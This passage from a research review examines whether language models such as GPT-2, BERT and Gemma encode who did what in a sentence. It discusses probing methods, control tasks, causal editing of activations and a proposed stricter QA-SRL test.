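Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and most classifiers that used the hidden units got less than 60%. The best, on the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small, averaged about 63%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the constructions in the test, so it had not learned anything general about roles.

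Attention heads did much better. These are the parts of an attention layer that determine how much each word draws on each of the others. A classifier using the attention weights of a single head in BERT got 79% right, and its accuracy was about the same however much the two sentences differed in grammar. In that head, the verb drew more on the giver than on the recipient in most constructions, wherever the giver stood in the sentence.

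The 79% is slightly inflated because the head was the best of 144. Denning and colleagues could test heads only in BERT, because their method needs a model in which words can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. They compare the 79% with a human figure of 70.3%, but that is the share of people who rated pairs with matching roles as more similar than pairs with opposite roles. It measures how much roles influence judgements of similarity, and people would surely do better if asked who gave the milk.

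Newer models do well on some sentences where simple rules fail. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested 31 models with questions that closely resemble those of QA-SRL. For example, they asked "Who did the student like?" about the sentence "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". Choosing the person nearest "liked" gives the student, but the answer is the teacher. GPT-5 got 98% of such questions right. People got 32%, though they saw the words one at a time and had five seconds to answer.

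GPT-5 did worse when word order and plausibility both pointed to the wrong role. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer ran and what the man hunted is not stated, so the expected answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "no". GPT-5 answered "no" 32% of the time at its low reasoning setting and 87% at its high one. These are answers to prompts, so they show what the model can do but not what its activations contain.

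### What the probe may work out for itself

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, report a result that seems at first to contradict Denning and colleagues. They also examined activations at the full stop, in seven language models, and trained a separate six-layer network to reconstruct the preceding sentence from them. The network reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The captain helped the baker", word for word. To do so, it had to distinguish this sentence from "The baker helped the captain", so the activations contained enough information to determine who helped whom.

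The two results are compatible because the reconstruction needs only the words in their order. On sentences with more varied grammar, McCoy and colleagues approximated the activations much better by pairing each word with its position in the sentence, counted from both ends, than by pairing it with its grammatical position. The activation at the full stop therefore seems to encode mainly word order. A reader or a sufficiently powerful network can derive the roles from word order, but the linear classifiers of Denning and colleagues could not.

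A general problem with probes is that a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole sentence, as *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* points out. The paper's control tasks give each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. If "lawyer" gets label 17, it keeps that label whatever its role.

The table compares probes that predict each word's part of speech with probes that pick out the word it grammatically depends on. The second task is closer to QA-SRL because the probe has to choose a position in the sentence. The control for this task randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed target, which was either the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last.

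| Probe | Task | Real task | Random control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | parts of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | parts of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear (multiplies two words' activations) | grammatical links | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | grammatical links | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For grammatical links, the larger probe learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than it learned English grammar. Its high accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the activations encode the grammar. The same comparison can change which layer looks best. Probes on two layers of ELMo reached 97.2% and 96.6% accuracy on parts of speech, but the second was more selective by 5.4 points.

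Griffiths and Musolesi have a good reply to the objection about capacity. Their probe has only 1,538 weights in the Medium model and scores each word separately, so it cannot check which of two people came first. Any information about how the words relate must already be in the activations.

But their main experiment also trained the embeddings, which add about 23 million weights in Medium, so it is hard to call the probe small. In their stricter check, which trained only about 2,300 weights, little of the gain from pre-training remained.

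They did not run a control task. A control task for QA-SRL could give each verb a random answering rule, such as "always the first noun phrase" or "always the last", and train the probe on those rules. If the probe learned them nearly as well as it learned the real answers, its score on the real answers could come from memorising how to answer for particular verbs.

Control tasks assume that a model's activations cannot help a probe predict random labels, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. If they can, a high control score does not always show that the probe is too powerful. The paper tested a probe that works through a prompt to the model, which scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels. By the usual reasoning, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite.

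Recent work has concentrated on controls for specific shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from one point in a model's reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Early points succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting how early a point was. The control for this shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position, and the real probes did better than the control in all 50 cases. QA-SRL has a similar problem, because the doer usually comes early in an English sentence. A test can remove it by using equal numbers of sentences with the doer first and with the doer last.

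In addition to the comparison with random labels, *Excess Separability* (2026) compares a probe's score with that of the strongest classifier that uses only surface features. For QA-SRL, this classifier could be given only the question word, the position of each phrase and whether the phrase names a person, a thing, a time or a place. Only the part of the probe's score above the classifier's would count as evidence that the activations contain roles.

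### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can recover information that has no effect on what the model writes. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes the availability of information from its causal use. Some researchers now limit their claims accordingly. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), for instance, uses probe accuracy to measure how well information can be decoded and makes no causal claims.

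Experiments on older models suggest that the two can come apart for roles. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, compared "which customer the waitress served" with "which waitress the customer served". The verb "served" fits the first phrase much better. A model that uses the roles should therefore give the verb a higher surprisal in the second, where

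surprisal = −log₂ P(verb | preceding words).

Lee and colleagues tested seven versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, all from 2018 and 2019. Swapping the two people raised surprisal less than replacing one with somebody unsuitable, and had no effect in GPT-2 Small. Probes for telling fitting verbs from unfitting ones did little better than chance on GPT-2 Small, but reached about 70% on GPT-2 Medium and the large BERT, and 80 to 90% on the large RoBERTa.

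For another set of sentences, the probes were almost perfect on every model. But in that set, the fitting verbs ended in "-ed" ("The hearty meal was devoured") and the unfitting ones in "-ing" ("was devouring"), so the probes only had to recognise the ending.

GPT-2 Small nevertheless had an attention head that seemed to track the subject. It gave 53% of its attention from the verb to the subject and 18% to the object, and these figures hardly changed when the people swapped places. Lee and colleagues infer that the models probably distinguish the roles correctly but have trouble using them to judge the verb. This inference is shaky because the subject in the example comes directly before the verb ("the waitress served"), so a head that favoured the nearest noun would produce much the same numbers.

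Experimenters can test directly whether a model uses a piece of information by changing its activations and watching what it does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for truth instead of roles. They used a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion weights. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features, to obtain 16,384 features. They ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

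They then removed small groups of features and counted how often the model changed its answer. Removing features that were on both lists changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on the size of the group. Removing an equally large group that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Even so, much of what the probe relied on had little effect on the model's answers.

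Tiwari and colleagues build on amnesic probing, an earlier method in which experimenters erase the information that a probe has found and check whether the model behaves differently. Experiments with this method showed that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of the information to the model. Tiwari and colleagues also cite a later requirement that the erasure remove all of the information in question and nothing else.

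By this standard, Griffiths and Musolesi's ablations of agent neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia don't show whether the models use those neurons, because the study measured only the effect on the probe's answers. A test of use would check whether the models' own predictions about who did what also get worse without the neurons.

### Editing a sentence's structure inside the model

Two papers from August 2026 describe a form in which a model might store such information, and test it by editing the activations. The difficulty for any such account is that a plain sum of word meanings would be the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". A tensor product representation, an idea from cognitive science, avoids this by combining each word (the filler) with its place in the structure (the role) before adding up:

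h = f_cats ⊗ r_subject + f_chase ⊗ r_verb + f_dogs ⊗ r_object.

Each f and r is a list of numbers, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. To recover the subject, one multiplies h by a list u that gives 1 when multiplied by r_subject and 0 when multiplied by the other two roles. Everything except the subject then drops out:

h u = f_cats × 1 + f_chase × 0 + f_dogs × 0 = f_cats.

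A role question works in much the same way, since "What chases something?" specifies a role and the answer is its filler. A linear probe can do this calculation too. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) derived probes from the formula, without training them on the task, and they largely matched the accuracy of trained probes on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". In that paper, though, "role" means a grammatical position such as subject, not a semantic role such as agent.

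McCoy and colleagues tested whether a model uses structure of this kind. They gave GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, tasks such as rewriting a sentence in the present tense or turning an active sentence into a passive one. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they could subtract the term that marks "polite" as describing the object and add the one that marks it as describing the subject. The model should then write as if the economists were the polite ones.

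In the present-tense task, edits that moved an adjective in this way worked 98% of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit, including edits to arithmetic, logic and computer code, was 90.3%. Edits that followed the grammatical structure worked well, while those that followed only word order mostly failed.

This is evidence of use, which no probe score can provide. It also suggests that activations reflect grammar more when a task depends on it, since McCoy and colleagues had found that when the models read sentences without a task, activations at the full stops mainly reflected word order. But all the sentences in the language tasks were active, with a subject, a verb and an object, so the experiment cannot distinguish a model that tracks who acted from one that tracks grammatical subjects.

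Zhang and McCoy came closer to testing whether models represent the doer. They gave three models a sentence such as "the linguist will see the student", followed by "the student will be seen by the", and had them predict the next word. When they copied an activation from this run into a run about an actor, at the right layer and word, the answer shifted from the actor towards the linguist. Edits calculated from the formula had almost exactly the same effect (correlations above 0.999).

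The right answer is the doer, although it now comes at the end of a passive sentence. But a model could also find it by naming whichever person the second sentence has not yet mentioned, without any information about who saw whom.

### A stricter QA-SRL test

Researchers could combine the best parts of these experiments with the QA-SRL format. Such a test would have four components.

Every sentence is new and describes two people, either of whom could have done the action. Each pair of people appears in both orders and in several constructions, including passives and sentences like "It was the author who the lawyer saved". As in Denning and colleagues' second experiment, the probe trains on some constructions and is tested on others. Each difficult sentence also has a simpler counterpart, a design that Amouyal and colleagues used for every structure they tested. If the probe fails on both,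 the problem is probably the question format, not the grammar.

The probe answers two questions about each sentence with the roles reversed, such as "Who saved someone?" and "Who did someone save?" The test counts a set of sentences as correct only if every answer in it is right. The nearest-person, word-order and plausibility rules each answer half of the eight questions about the lawyer and the author correctly, so none of them would get the set right. A program that chose between the two people at random would get all eight right once in 256 attempts on average.

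**Baselines.** The same probe also runs under three weaker conditions:

- on an untrained model of the same design, with exactly the same weights open to training;
- on the question alone, with a blank token in place of every word of the sentence, so that only the question and the usual position of answers can help;
- on the sentence alone, without the question. Here the probe has to give the same answer to both opposed questions, so it can get at most half of them right.

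Griffiths and Musolesi included the untrained model but neither of the other two controls. Researchers could also run all three on ordinary QA-SRL sentences to measure how much of a published score depends on connecting the question with the sentence. A control with random answering rules would check for memorisation.

The experimenters edit the model's activations to swap the two people's roles, then check both the probe's answers and the model's own predictions. The prompt should mention neither person or both, to avoid the problem with Zhang and McCoy's sentences. For example, after "The lawyer saved the author", the model could complete "The person who needed help was the". If the edit changes the probe's answer but not this completion, the probe has found information that the model does not use here.

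| Objection | Part of the test that addresses it |
|---|---|
| The question word gives away the answer | Both participants are people |
| Word meaning identifies the doer | Each pair appears in both orders |
| Word order identifies the doer | Varied constructions, with some kept for the test |
| The probe ignores the question | Opposed questions and the sentence-only baseline |
| An untrained network would do as well | The untrained-model baseline |
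| The probe has memorised the task | Random answering rules |
| The model does not use the information | Edits that should change the model's own predictions |

A good result on this test would be much stronger evidence than a high score on Wikipedia sentences, but a bad result would be harder to interpret. *Excess Separability*, summarising Belinkov's survey of probing, notes that a negative result from a linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the model. The roles might be in another layer, in the attention heads, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

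Even a good result in English may not hold in other languages. The test's questions and constructions are English, and "Who saved someone?" differs from "Who did someone save?" only in word order and the use of "did". Russian and German mark roles partly with word endings, so a test in those languages would need its own sentences and its own ways of forming opposed questions. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' surprisal showed different patterns for role reversals in English, German and Mandarin.

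The test also covers only single sentences. In "The lawyer met the author at the river. She pulled her out", a reader has to use the context, and perhaps guess, to work out who saved whom. Success on isolated sentences does not show that a model can keep track of roles through a story, where the same people act and are acted on many times. It also does not show how the model handles sentences with the usual clues, since the model might rely on plausibility whenever it can.

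Finally, models may have seen the test data before. Griffiths and Musolesi took their training text and test sentences from Wikipedia, and report no check for overlap. Seeing a sentence in training could make a model's activations for it unusually informative, even though it does not reveal the answers to questions about the sentence. The risk is greater for large commercial models, because the QA-SRL questions and answers are online, as are the sentences that Denning and colleagues wrote. New sentences avoid the problem when first used, but once they are public they can end up in the training data of later models.
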